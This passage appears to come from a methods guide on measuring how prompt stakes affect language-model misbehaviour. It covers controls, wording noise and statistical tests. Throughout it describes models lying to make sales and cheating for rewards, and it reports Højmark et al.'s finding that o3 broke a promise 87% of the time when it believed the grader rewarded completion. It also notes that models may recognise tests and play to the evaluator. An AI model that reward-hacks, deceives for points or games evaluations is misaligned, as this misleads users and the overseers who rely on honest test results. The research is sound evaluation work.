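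These differences could exaggerate an effect of stakes or hide one. If the assurance of no tracking encouraged lying and the points did too, the two could cancel out, leaving the rate of lying the same at every level. Two of the other tasks have similar problems. In Village Commons, a game about contributing to a shared pool, the highest level ends with an instruction to accumulate as many tokens as possible. In the email-sorting task, only the highest level includes the information that messages on a certain topic count against the agent's metric, which shows the agent how it could gain by misbehaving.

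A cleaner version of the Sales levels needs one sentence:

> You earn {N} points per successful sale.

The number of points, N, could be 100, 300 or 900, so that the reward rises ninefold while the goal, grammar and length of the prompt stay the same. The sentence about the primary metric may be worth studying as a separate factor. Including it in half the runs at each reward level would separate its effect from that of the points. Tracking can also be tested separately, by comparing "Your performance is tracked" with "Your performance is not tracked" while the reward stays at 300.

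### Numbers and severity words are also text

Even if only the number stating the stakes changes between prompts, models can react to that number for reasons unrelated to what it is worth. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two copies of a model played ten rounds and tried to keep their penalties low. In each round, each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10.

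They then multiplied all these penalties by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. This doesn't change which move is better or by what proportion, so a player that cares only about its penalties, and not about how they are written, should play the same way at every scale. All five models changed their behaviour by more than chance would explain. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the ten scales, and Grok 4.20's by 64, from 27% to 91%.

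The largest changes came with the smallest penalties, which were fractions such as 0.06. Han and colleagues don't attribute this to the size of the stakes, because 0.06 also looks different from 6 or 60. The same ambiguity would arise in an experiment that raised an incentive from $0.50 to $50.

Changing the unit can help separate the effect of an amount from the effect of its numeral. A reward of "100 cents" is worth the same as "1 dollar" but shares its numeral with "100 dollars". A model that responds to value should treat 100 cents like 1 dollar, while one that responds to the numeral should treat it like 100 dollars. The words "cents" and "dollars" have associations of their own, so the test is worth repeating with another pair of units, such as minutes and hours.

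An amount may also lead the model to guess at facts the prompt leaves out, as the simulated shopper did when it inferred past prices from the current one. Gui and Toubia addressed this by stating in the prompt that the price was drawn at random, and from what range. This improved predictions of human purchases in every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%. A stakes experiment could add "A lottery sets the reward for each sale, between 100 and 900 points", so that a high reward no longer suggests that the product is hard to sell. But this makes the prompt look more like an experiment, which may itself change how a model behaves.

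Filling in the missing facts by hand is riskier, because an added detail can become the deciding factor. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, which is not how people usually shop.

Severity words such as "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic" are harder to control than numbers because each also changes the tone of the prompt. Lin warns against manipulating the language associated with a cause instead of the cause itself. For example, the phrase "Everyone agrees that..." may produce conformist language without creating any social pressure. Where possible, a prompt should use a quantity instead of a severity word, as in "If the tests fail, customers lose access for {N} hours". If the experiment has to use severity words, it should use several for each level, so that the result for the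 highest level doesn't depend on the word "catastrophic".

### Control conditions

A *placebo* puts the same numbers where they should not matter. The Sales template can hold two numbers:

> You earn {N} points per successful sale. The catalogue number is {M}.

In the main experiment, the reward N takes the values 100, 300 and 900 while the catalogue number M stays at 300. In the placebo, N stays at 300 and M varies. Both sets of prompts have the same layout and length, and they share the prompt in which both numbers are 300. If lying rises as much with the catalogue number as with the reward, the model is probably reacting to large numbers. If lying doesn't change with the catalogue number, that explanation is unlikely, but this doesn't rule out that the model infers something from the size of the reward.

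A control prompt can also use a placebo sentence of the same length as the one being tested. For example, "This is your current product catalogue" could replace "This is your primary performance metric", which has the same number of words. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this kind of control to study whether explanations help AI judges. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo, differences that could be due to chance. Average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The empty placebo text produced more than half of the increase in confidence, which might otherwise have seemed to come entirely from the content of the explanations.

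A *reversed incentive* rewards the opposite behaviour. The hardest version of the Sales task uses defective products that an honest seller can't sell, so the reversal needs only one new word:

> You earn {N} points per declined sale.

Honest answers now earn the reward, although the prompt doesn't mention honesty. If the model responds to the reward, it should lie less as N rises. If it lies more as N rises under both versions, something other than the reward is causing the increase, such as a general sense of pressure.

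The two slopes also allow a rough estimate of each influence. Let a be the effect of the payoff per step and s the effect of everything that both versions share, such as larger numbers or a more tense tone. The slope is then s + a in the original version and s − a in the reversed one, so

> a = (original slope − reversed slope) / 2
>
> s = (original slope + reversed slope) / 2

With slopes of +6 and −2 percentage points per step, the payoff accounts for 4 points and the shared influences for 2. This assumes that the payoff has an equally strong effect in both directions, which may not be true of a model trained to be honest.

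Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* why the two versions should be compared with each other and not just with a baseline. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other implied that it rewards honesty. They gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. With a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, both well below the rate before training on the documents.

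Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents drew attention to honesty, whichever behaviour they said the grader rewarded. Someone who had tested the earlier version with only the first set might have concluded that rewarding task completion makes a model more honest. Comparing the copies with each other shows a 16-point effect in the expected direction.

They used training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. A slot design has this weakness at every level of the incentive. Reversing the incentive doesn't fully remove it, because a model that guesses the experimenter wants it to follow the reward will do so in both directions.

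A *positive control* is a change that should certainly affect the behaviour. Without one, a flat slope could mean that the model ignores stakes or that the task can't register a change. Zhou and Ackerman needed one because the outcomes their models preferred had no reliable effect on how well the models wrote. They kept the outcome fixed and added a strong appeal for effort, and judges who could not see the prompts preferred the resulting text in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. This shows that the tasks and judges could detect a large improvement in writing, but they might have missed a small one.

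Explicit permission can serve as the positive control for misbehaviour. In one version of Bargaining, Zaman and colleagues told the agents that they could use strategic misrepresentation. If a model does not lie more even with permission, experimenters can conclude little from its failure to respond to the stakes. They can also check whether the model registered the amount at all by asking it, in separate runs, how many points a sale earns. Lin recommends such manipulation checks.

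The last safeguard is to check that each paraphrase changes only the wording. Rewriting "You earn 300 points per successful sale" as "Close the sale and collect 300 points" adds a command, and "You only get your 300 points if the buyer says yes" hints at a loss. Zaman and colleagues wrote a formal and a conversational paraphrase of each of their instructions about honesty, which ranged from forbidding misrepresentation to permitting it. They made sure that no paraphrase added a reward or a penalty.

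Ideally, the auditors do not know what the experiment is about. They can read each paraphrase with the amount hidden and mark anything that suggests a reward, a threat, urgency or supervision. Translations need the same check. Han and colleagues used existing templates in five languages, and the Arabic and Chinese versions described penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward.

### Does constant wording cancel out?

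Zaman and colleagues used a single wording for each condition. Their defense, which applies to many experiments, is that the wording is the same throughout, so it may affect absolute rates of manipulation but not comparisons between conditions. If an awkward phrase added ten points to every rate, for example, the differences between rates would stay the same.

The argument fails for Sales because the incentive text is not the same throughout. For a clean template, it still depends on an assumption, which these invented rates illustrate.

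| Template | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| B | 24% | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| C | 24% | 25% | 26% | 1 point |

The argument holds only if stakes have the same effect under every wording, that is, if there is no wording-by-stakes interaction. Templates A and B meet this condition, since B raises every rate by ten points and leaves the slope unchanged, but template C changes the slope. An experimenter who used only A would report a strong effect of stakes, while one who used only C would report almost none, even though each kept the wording constant. An experiment with one template can't test for this interaction.

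Three results give reason to doubt it. Ozer and Nti's sentence about pressure had a much larger effect later in a conversation than at the start. In *AfriSyCo*, the effect of assertive framing varied by a factor of two across three wordings. Han and colleagues found that, within every model, sensitivity to the payoff scale differed by a factor of about two between prompt languages, though the faults in the Arabic and Chinese templates may explain part of this.

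Each agent also had a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 22 points less with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one, but at the larger scales it cooperated 21 points more. The effect of raising the scale on cooperation therefore differed by 43 points between the two personas. A persona changes a prompt's meaning as well as its wording, so careful paraphrases would probably produce smaller differences. But a persona is the kind of background detail that an experimenter might write once, keep constant and assume to be harmless.

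Multiplying the odds by a given factor moves a rate near 50% by many more percentage points than a rate near zero. Two templates with different starting rates can therefore show different slopes even if higher stakes multiply the odds equally under both.

Zaman and colleagues tested whether their results held under paraphrasing, and the effect of the instructions about honesty stayed much the same. But they paraphrased only those instructions, in two of the six tasks, and kept the incentive at a single level, so the check supports their comparison between instructions without testing whether the effect of the incentives depends on wording. To test that, they would have had to run all three incentive levels under each paraphrase. Lin recommends this kind of design, which crosses the change of interest with changes that should be irrelevant.

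## Measuring the noise floor and choosing how many wordings to run

Running every wording at every stakes level shows whether the effect of stakes depends on wording. It also lets the experimenter measure and lower the noise floor, often without extra runs.

This works because averaging K independent quantities with the same variance (the square of the standard deviation) divides that variance by K. Extra runs therefore shrink the sampling noise, and extra wordings shrink the wording noise.

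### The parts of a misbehaviour rate

Number the stakes levels so that they average zero. Three equally spaced levels become x = −1, 0 and 1. The underlying rate of misbehaviour for wording k at level x is then

> rate = a + a_k + (b + b_k)·x + c_kx

| Term | Meaning | Standard deviation across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| a | Average rate over all wordings and levels | |
| b | Average slope, which the experiment sets out to estimate | |
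| a_k | How far wording k raises or lowers the rate at every level | t_a |
| b_k | How far the slope under wording k differs from the average slope (the wording-by-stakes interaction) | t_b |
| c_kx | Anything peculiar to wording k at level x, such as a phrase that sounds natural with $200 and odd with $900 | t_c |

The experimenter estimates this rate from a limited number of runs. Each run scores 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, so the scores have variance s² = p(1 − p), where p is the rate. At a rate of 20%, s² is 0.16. The observed rate in a cell of n runs has a sampling variance of s²/n.

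The slope of the best-fitting straight line is

> estimated slope = Σ x·(observed rate at level x) / S, where S = Σ x²

With three levels, S is 2 and the slope is half the difference between the rates at the highest and lowest levels. For the invented coding experiment, with rates of 14%, 20% and 26%, that gives (26 − 14)/2 = 6 percentage points per step.

### A different wording at each level

The three prompts in that experiment differed in phrasing, length and layout as well as in the sum of money, so each level had its own wording and its own a_k. The error in the observed rate at each level is a_k plus the sampling error, with a variance of t_a² + s²/n. The slope formula multiplies this error by x/S, and so multiplies its variance by x²/S². Adding up the levels gives Σx²/S² = 1/S, and therefore

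> Var(slope) ≈ (t_a² + s²/n) / S

The formula is approximate because it leaves out b_k and c_kx, which are usually smaller. Increasing the number of runs, n, reduces only the sampling term, so the variance cannot fall below t_a²/S. The noise floor is the square root of t_a²/S.

Suppose that wording shifts the rate by a typical 8 percentage points, so t_a = 0.08. With 200 runs per level, s²/n is 0.16/200 = 0.0008. The standard error of the slope (the typical size of its error) is then

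> Counting sampling noise only: √(0.0008 / 2) = 0.020
>
> Counting wording noise too: √((0.0064 + 0.0008) / 2) = 0.060
>
> With unlimited runs: √(0.0064 / 2) = 0.057

An analyst who ignores wording would report a slope of 6 points with a 95% interval from about 2 to 10. The correct interval runs from about −6 to 18, so the data are compatible with no effect of stakes. Even the wider interval assumes that the three wordings are random draws. If the phrasing grows more loaded as the stakes rise, as it does in the invented prompts, the slope is also biased, and standard errors don't account for that bias.

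Collecting more data makes the naive interval less likely to contain the true slope. With 200 runs per level, it would contain the slope about 49% of the time instead of 95%. With 2,000, it would do so only 17% of the time, because it would be much narrower but still centred on the wrong value. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in real data from language models judging which of two chatbots had answered better. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the choice of judge and judging prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the right answer only 78% of the time. In two other applications, Messing's naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. The naive standard error in the invented example is within that range, at 2 points instead of 6, or 67% too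 small.

A t_a of 8 points would not be surprising in an experiment with a single scenario, although it is larger than the variation *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) found on benchmarks. The paper measured how the scores of five leading models of the time varied across reworded versions of three benchmarks. The 15 variances ranged from 0.0000 to 0.0051, or standard deviations of roughly zero to 7 points. The median standard deviation was about 1.7 points, and only three exceeded 5. Some of this variation was not due to wording, because the paper also changed which questions it asked on one benchmark. But each score averaged over 198 to 5,700 questions, and an experiment with a single scenario has no such averaging.

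### The same wordings at every level

If each wording appears at every stakes level, the experimenter can calculate a separate slope for each one. For wording k, it is

> slope_k = b + b_k + Σ x·(c_kx + sampling error) / S

The term a_k has disappeared, because the slope formula multiplies it by Σx, which is zero. Averaging the slopes of K wordings gives

> Var(average slope) = t_b²/K + (t_c² + s²/n) / (K·S)

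The remaining wording noise is mostly the interaction, t_b. The example uses t_b = 0.03 and t_c = 0. The *AfriSyCo* results suggest that this value of t_b is reasonable. There, the standard deviation of the assertive framing effect across the three wordings was 37% of the average effect. If the effect of stakes varied in the same proportion, a slope of 6 points would have a t_b of about 2 points.

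Twenty wordings at three levels with 10 runs per cell use the same 600 runs as before. The variance is 0.0009/20 + 0.016/40 = 0.000445, so the standard error is 0.021, or 2.1 points, down from 6.0.

The table compares ways to allocate 600 runs. The margin of error is for a 95% interval when the experimenter has to estimate the standard error from how much the slope varies between wordings.

| Design | Runs per cell | Standard error | Noise floor | Margin of error |
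|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different wording at each level | 200 | 6.0 points | 5.7 points | No estimate possible |
| 1 wording at all levels | 200 | 3.6 | 3.0 | No estimate possible |
| 5 wordings at all levels | 40 | 2.4 | 1.3 | ±6.7 |
| 10 wordings at all levels | 20 | 2.2 | 0.9 | ±5.0 |
| 20 wordings at all levels | 10 | 2.1 | 0.7 | ±4.4 |
| 40 wordings at all levels | 5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | ±4.2 |

Sampling noise contributes the same amount in every row because the total number of runs is the same. A single slot template, like those in the previous section, removes a large part of the wording noise but provides no way to measure how much is left. Five wordings provide a rough estimate, but a standard deviation calculated from five numbers is unreliable, so the interval has to be wide. Going beyond about 20 wordings gains little in this example. With a t_b of 10 points instead of 3, though, going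 from 5 wordings to 20 would reduce the standard error from 4.9 points to 3.0.

Some wordings cannot appear at every level. "Catastrophic", for example, can't describe low stakes. Then a_k no longer cancels, and only using more wordings at each level can reduce its effect. With the same figures and 600 runs, three severity phrases per level would give a standard error of 3.8 points, and 20 would give 2.4.

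Researchers who compare models use the same cancellation when they give both models the same questions. A hard question lowers both models' scores, just as a provocative wording raises the rate at every stakes level, and both effects cancel in the difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much this helps, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis treats them as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

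Wang also split the remaining error into prediction noise, from a model's varying answers to the same question, and data noise, from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was typically larger. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half that from prediction noise. On 500 software tasks, comparing two versions of one model in training, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Sampling noise is also larger than wording noise in the invented experiment once the wordings are crossed with the stakes levels, contributing 0.0004 to the variance compared with 0.000045 from wording. However, all of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, and it is unknown whether misbehaviour follows the same pattern.

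### Estimating wording noise from the data

With crossed wordings, the experimenter can estimate the standard error of the average slope without knowing t_b, t_c or s², by calculating one slope per wording, taking the standard deviation of those slopes, and dividing by √K. Wording noise and sampling noise both widen the spread of the slopes, so the estimate includes both.

The separate components matter for planning, because they determine whether the next experiment needs more wordings or more runs. A pilot can estimate them by subtraction:

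> t_a² + t_c²/L = variance of the wordings' average rates − s²/(n·L)
>
> t_b² + t_c²/S = variance of the wordings' slopes − s²/(n·S)

Here L is the number of stakes levels. The average of p(1 − p)/(n − 1) across the cells gives s²/n. Separating t_b from t_c is rarely necessary, since more runs per cell reduce neither.

In a pilot with ten wordings, three levels and 20 runs per cell, the ten average rates might have a standard deviation of 9.5 points (a variance of 0.0090). Sampling noise accounts for 0.16/60 = 0.0027 of that variance, leaving 0.0063, and the square root gives a t_a of about 8 points. If the ten slopes have a standard deviation of 7 points (a variance of 0.0049), sampling noise accounts for 0.008/2 = 0.0040, leaving 0.0009 and a t_b of 3 points.

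Without the subtraction, the reported t_b would be 7 points, more than twice the right figure. Wang had the same problem when estimating data noise from five answers per question. Without a correction for the small number of answers, the estimates were off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions, because adding questions doesn't remove a bias that is present in every one.

A pilot of this size still gives only rough estimates. The 95% interval would run from about 4 to 17 points for t_a and from zero to 11 for t_b. The pilot can show that wording shifts the overall rate a good deal, but it can't distinguish a negligible interaction from a serious one. A small pilot estimate of t_b is therefore little reason to run the main experiment with one wording. It is safer to use many wordings in the main experiment and calculate the error bar from the spread of their slopes.

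Each cell needs at least two runs to separate the components. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, notes that its own statistical model can't distinguish the interaction from the sampling noise with only one run per cell. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used many more runs. It gave two judge models 40 items under 48 prompts, with four repeats of each combination, and later added 32 more repeats per combination for one of the judges.

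For larger or unbalanced designs, standard software can fit all the components at once. Messing uses a linear mixed model, which treats wordings and questions as random draws from larger populations, and reports that a small pilot led to the same broad recommendations as a full run eight times its size. For yes-or-no outcomes, a generalized linear mixed model is often better because it can model the odds of misbehaviour instead of the rate. This makes a difference in starting rates less likely to look like a difference in slopes.

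The variance components should be estimated on the model under study. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) found that 12% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas came from the interaction between model and prompt, because a prompt that greatly helped one model did little for another.

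### Dividing a budget between wordings, scenarios and repeats

For a fixed number of runs, more wordings with fewer repeats never increases the error in the formula above. Repeats are worthwhile because wordings have a cost of their own, as someone has to write each one and check that it keeps the meaning. If a new wording costs W, a run costs R and there are L levels, the most efficient number of runs per cell is

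> n = √( (s²/S) / (t_b² + t_c²/S) × W / (L·R) )

In the example, s²/S is 0.08 and t_b² is 0.0009. If writing and checking a wording costs as much as 30 runs, the best choice is about 30 runs per cell. If it costs as much as three runs, the best choice is 9. At the higher cost, raising t_b from 3 points to 9 would reduce the best choice from 30 runs per cell to 10, because new wordings would be more valuable.

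Recommendations from other studies on how many times to repeat a prompt may have a different purpose. To decide whether a model refuses a particular request, Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, and ten to match the most common response more than 97% of the time. An experimenter estimating an average slope doesn't need to classify each prompt correctly.

Lior and colleagues offer a method for choosing the number of wordings. The experimenter sets a tolerance, such as an error of at most 1 point with a probability of at least 90%, and runs a reference model on about 100 reworded versions of the test. The average over all 100 serves as an estimate of the true average. The experimenter then draws many smaller subsets and finds the smallest subset size whose averages meet the tolerance. By a normal approximation, about 8 wordings are enough at the median variance they found, but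 the largest variance requires about 140, more than the 100 versions in their reference set.

The same method works for slopes. If t_b is 3 points, estimating the average slope to within 1 point takes about 25 wordings, even with unlimited runs, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 6. Lior and colleagues suggest that experimenters who can't run the recommended number use fewer wordings and accept a larger margin of error.

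They also found that the number of wordings Llama-3.1-8B needed was a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheap model could be used for the preliminary work. This may not hold for misbehaviour, because a small model might never attempt a cheat that a large one sometimes attempts, and its cheating rate would then hardly vary with wording.

Scenarios add another layer. If the effect of stakes differs between a coding task and an email task, more wordings of the coding task will not reveal it. Let t_d be the standard deviation of the slope across scenarios. With J scenarios and K wordings of each,

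> Var(average slope) = t_d²/J + t_b²/(J·K) + (t_c² + s²/n) / (J·K·S)

Suppose t_d is 4 points and an experiment has 10 runs per cell and 600 runs in total. The standard error for the average over scenarios is 4.5 points with one scenario and 20 wordings, but 2.5 points with ten scenarios and two wordings each. An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about misbehaviour in general should therefore prioritise adding scenarios, then wordings, then repeats.

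Messing's results for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, support this order. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and wording accounted for 2.7%. Asking each question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added questions first and added wordings only once the questions had run out. But these figures are for the level of a score. An experiment on stakes needs the same breakdown for slopes, meaning how much the score changes as the stakes change, and the variance there may be split differently.

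When the model works as an agent, its results also depend on the harness, the software that sets the system prompt, the tools and the loop in which the agent acts. Messing treats each harness as another wording. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that use a command line, the published error bars separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing allowed for variation between harnesses, they separated none. An incentive experiment in a single harness may have the same kind of error, which rewording the task description would not reveal.

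When a language model judges what counts as misbehaviour, the choice of judge may matter more than these choices about wording. On a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 44% of the variance to the judge and less than 0.5% to the average effect of the judge's prompt. Using the same judge at every stakes level cancels out constant strictness or leniency, but it can't correct for a judge that becomes stricter when the transcript mentions more money.

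### Choosing the wordings

The formulas treat the wordings as a random sample, but there is no complete list of ways to write a prompt to sample from. For multiple-choice questions, Habba, Arviv and colleagues built a usable substitute in *DOVE*. They listed five features of a prompt and the values each could take: 13 phrasings of the instruction, 6 styles of option label, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options, and either no solved examples or five. Combining them gives 6,552 versions of every question. Each feature on its own affected accuracy, and the phrasing alone made a difference of 8 points for one Mistral model.

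Experimenters can sample the combinations instead of running them all. For a stakes experiment, a script can draw one value of each feature at random for each new template, then fill in the amount for each stakes level. Twenty such templates will vary the phrasing, sentence order, layout and order of any options together.

People or a language model can write the phrasings. Using a model is cheaper, and for *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, a single model with 14 billion parameters wrote 2,128 of the 2,131 prompt variants. But one model's paraphrases may resemble one another in vocabulary, length and tone while all differing from what a person would have written.

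Splitting the interaction into two parts shows the consequences. Let u be the standard deviation of the slope between sources of paraphrases and w the standard deviation within one source, so that t_b² = u² + w². With K paraphrases from a single source, wording contributes

> u² + w²/K

to the variance, but the spread of the slopes shows only w. Suppose u is 2 points and w is 2.2, which together make up the t_b of 3 points in the example. Twenty paraphrases from one model would then produce a reported standard error of 2.1 points when the true one is 2.9. Five paraphrases from each of four sources would bring the true figure down to 2.3.

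The size of u in practice is an open question, but results from Romanou and colleagues suggest that it can matter. GPT-5's scores on GPT-4o's paraphrases agreed closely with one another but not with its score on the original questions. A sensible compromise is to have several people independently write some of the templates from a description of the scenario, and to have models from different developers write the rest. The analyst can then compare the average slope for each source.

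Variants that change the task cause the opposite problem by inflating the wording noise. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. One of five MMLU prompts broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off as a result. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

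The study by Haase and colleagues shows how much this distinction matters. They asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on each model, and scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeats of the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |
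| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

Half of the ten prompts changed the instructions, so the 36.4% reflects more than wording noise. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Average scores ranged from 3.46 to 3.89 across all ten prompts, but only from 3.48 to 3.63 across the original and the four prompts with minor changes (a rephrasing, a formatting tweak, a new order and added typos). The variance among these five averages is about a seventh of the variance among all ten.

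Even the minor changes were not all neutral. The rephrased prompt, which had the highest score of the five, asked for ideas that "go beyond typical uses". The formatting tweak, which banned titles and colons, barely affected average originality, but GPT-5.1's average number of ideas fell from 216 to 126. Since a variant can barely affect one outcome and substantially affect another, an experimenter who measures several kinds of misbehaviour should estimate the wording noise for each.

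The experimenter should settle which wordings to include before seeing any results. It is legitimate to discard a template because someone notices that it contains a threat, but discarding one because it produced an odd slope makes the wording noise look smaller than it is.

### Is variation between wordings really noise?

A critic could object that these differences are not noise. If a model cheats in 60% of runs under one wording and 10% under another, both rates are facts about the model, and anyone who uses the first wording will see cheating at the 60% rate. Averaging over wordings would then hide the behaviour the experiment was designed to find.

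The objection is correct about the facts, but whether a real difference counts as noise depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the same distinction for benchmarks. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions is a different quantity from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because the questions are only a sample of that population, so two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

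A company whose product uses one fixed prompt may need only the slope under that prompt. Variation between wordings then doesn't matter, and with 200 runs per level the standard error is 2.0 points. But the claim that "higher stakes make this model cheat more" also covers prompts nobody has tried, so the choice of wordings adds error, just as the choice of respondents does in an opinion poll.

An experimenter making a general claim should report the spread of the slopes as well as their average. If the average slope is 6 points, t_b is 3, and the slopes follow a normal distribution, about 95% of wordings have slopes between 0 and 12. The average alone can hide the wording that matters most for safety. If stakes had no effect under 19 wordings but raised the rate from 10% to 90% under the twentieth, the average slope would be only 2 points, which describes none of the 20 wordings.

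The average also depends on how much weight each wording gets. Lior and colleagues treat all versions with the same meaning as equally likely, which is convenient but unlikely to match how people write. If most users type short, informal requests, a sample that is half formal paragraphs will give an inaccurate average for those users. Experimenters who have records of real prompts can weight each kind of wording by how often it appears in them.

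Rare wordings matter for risk because users will eventually send them to a widely used model, but a sample designed to estimate an average is a poor way to find them. A random sample of 20 wordings has a 36% chance of missing a type that makes up 5% of all prompts, and an 82% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. A 95% chance of including at least one example requires 59 wordings for the 5% type and 299 for the 1% type. Searching deliberately for bad wordings would be more efficient, as long as the results are excluded from the estimate of the average.

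Any wording with an alarming slope then needs fresh runs. With 10 runs per cell, sampling noise alone gives each wording's slope a standard error of about 9 points. In the example, the steepest of 20 measured slopes would typically be around 24 points, even though few of the true slopes exceed 12. If the slope is still steep in several hundred new runs with the same wording, the experimenter has found a real failure under that wording.

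## Testing for a trend across stakes levels

A significance test helps an experimenter judge whether a slope could be due to chance. It produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if stakes had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. Most textbook tests for a trend assume independent observations, but runs that share a wording are not independent, because a provocative phrase raises the chance of misbehaviour in all of them.

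### Counting runs as independent evidence

The invented coding experiment, with 200 runs per level and a different wording for each level, had a slope of 6 points. A test that pools the runs accounts only for sampling noise, so it uses a standard error of 2 points and gives a p-value of 0.003. With the true standard error of 6 points, from the previous section, the p-value is 0.32.

Now suppose that stakes have no effect at all. The pooled test still finds a trend whenever the estimated slope is more than 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points from zero. Since the slope really varies with a standard error of 6 points, the chance of a false alarm is

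> P(|Z| > 3.9 / 6) = P(|Z| > 0.65) ≈ 51%

where Z is a standard normal variable. The test should be wrong 5% of the time and is wrong about half the time. Collecting more runs makes it worse, as the table shows.

| Typical shift due to wording | False alarms with 200 runs per level | False alarms with 2,000 runs per level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 2 points | 11% | 42% |
| 4 points | 26% | 67% |
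| 8 points | 51% | 83% |

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers commit it when they test a few words or sentences, ignore the variation among them, and draw a conclusion about language in general.

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain the fallacy with a thought experiment. One experimenter believes that people perform some task better on nouns than on verbs, and another believes the opposite, but there is actually no difference. Each tests participants on a random handful of nouns and verbs. If the first happens to draw easy nouns and the second easy verbs, both can get significant results, in opposite directions. Recruiting more participants would make both more confident. In simulations of experiments with words, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*,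 found that standard tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases, about as bad as the 51% above.

Ball and colleagues then showed that the same problem affects tests of language models. They had GPT-4 count how often "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches, with 500 runs for each combination of wording and list length. The two wordings differed mainly in whether the question or the list came first.

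| Items in the list | Correct, question first | Correct, list first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% |

With 15 items, the usual margin of error is about 4 points for the first wording, but GPT-4 scored 27 points higher with the second. The usual margin is therefore only a lower bound on the uncertainty about how well GPT-4 counts. The table also shows accuracy falling steeply with length under both wordings, but the size of the drop at any one step is much less certain. From 10 items to 15, accuracy fell 28 points under one wording and 8 under the other.

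### How a re-analysis changed the GSM-Symbolic result

Allowing for this kind of grouping can change a published conclusion. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 study, took 100 school mathematics problems from a benchmark and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. It reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals, and took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

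In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and analysed their answers with logistic mixed models. These gave each problem its own difficulty level, so that 51 answers to versions of one problem did not count as 51 independent observations. They also refitted the mixed model to 2,000 random bootstrap resamples of the data. Each resample kept or dropped whole problems, so the results reflected how much the drop in accuracy varied from problem to problem.

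The drop was significant for eight of the 20 models. Testing 20 models raises the chance of a false positive, so Długosz and colleagues also applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. After the correction, the drop remained significant only for Microsoft's phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. When they adjusted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Raising a reward from $100 to $1,000,000 similarly puts larger numbers in an experiment's prompts.

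The other 12 models may also have been affected. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. These are not 19 independent results, because the models answered the same problems, but with 100 original problems a real drop can fail to reach significance. The re-analysis weakens the claims that the decline appeared in every model and that it must reflect a failure to reason.

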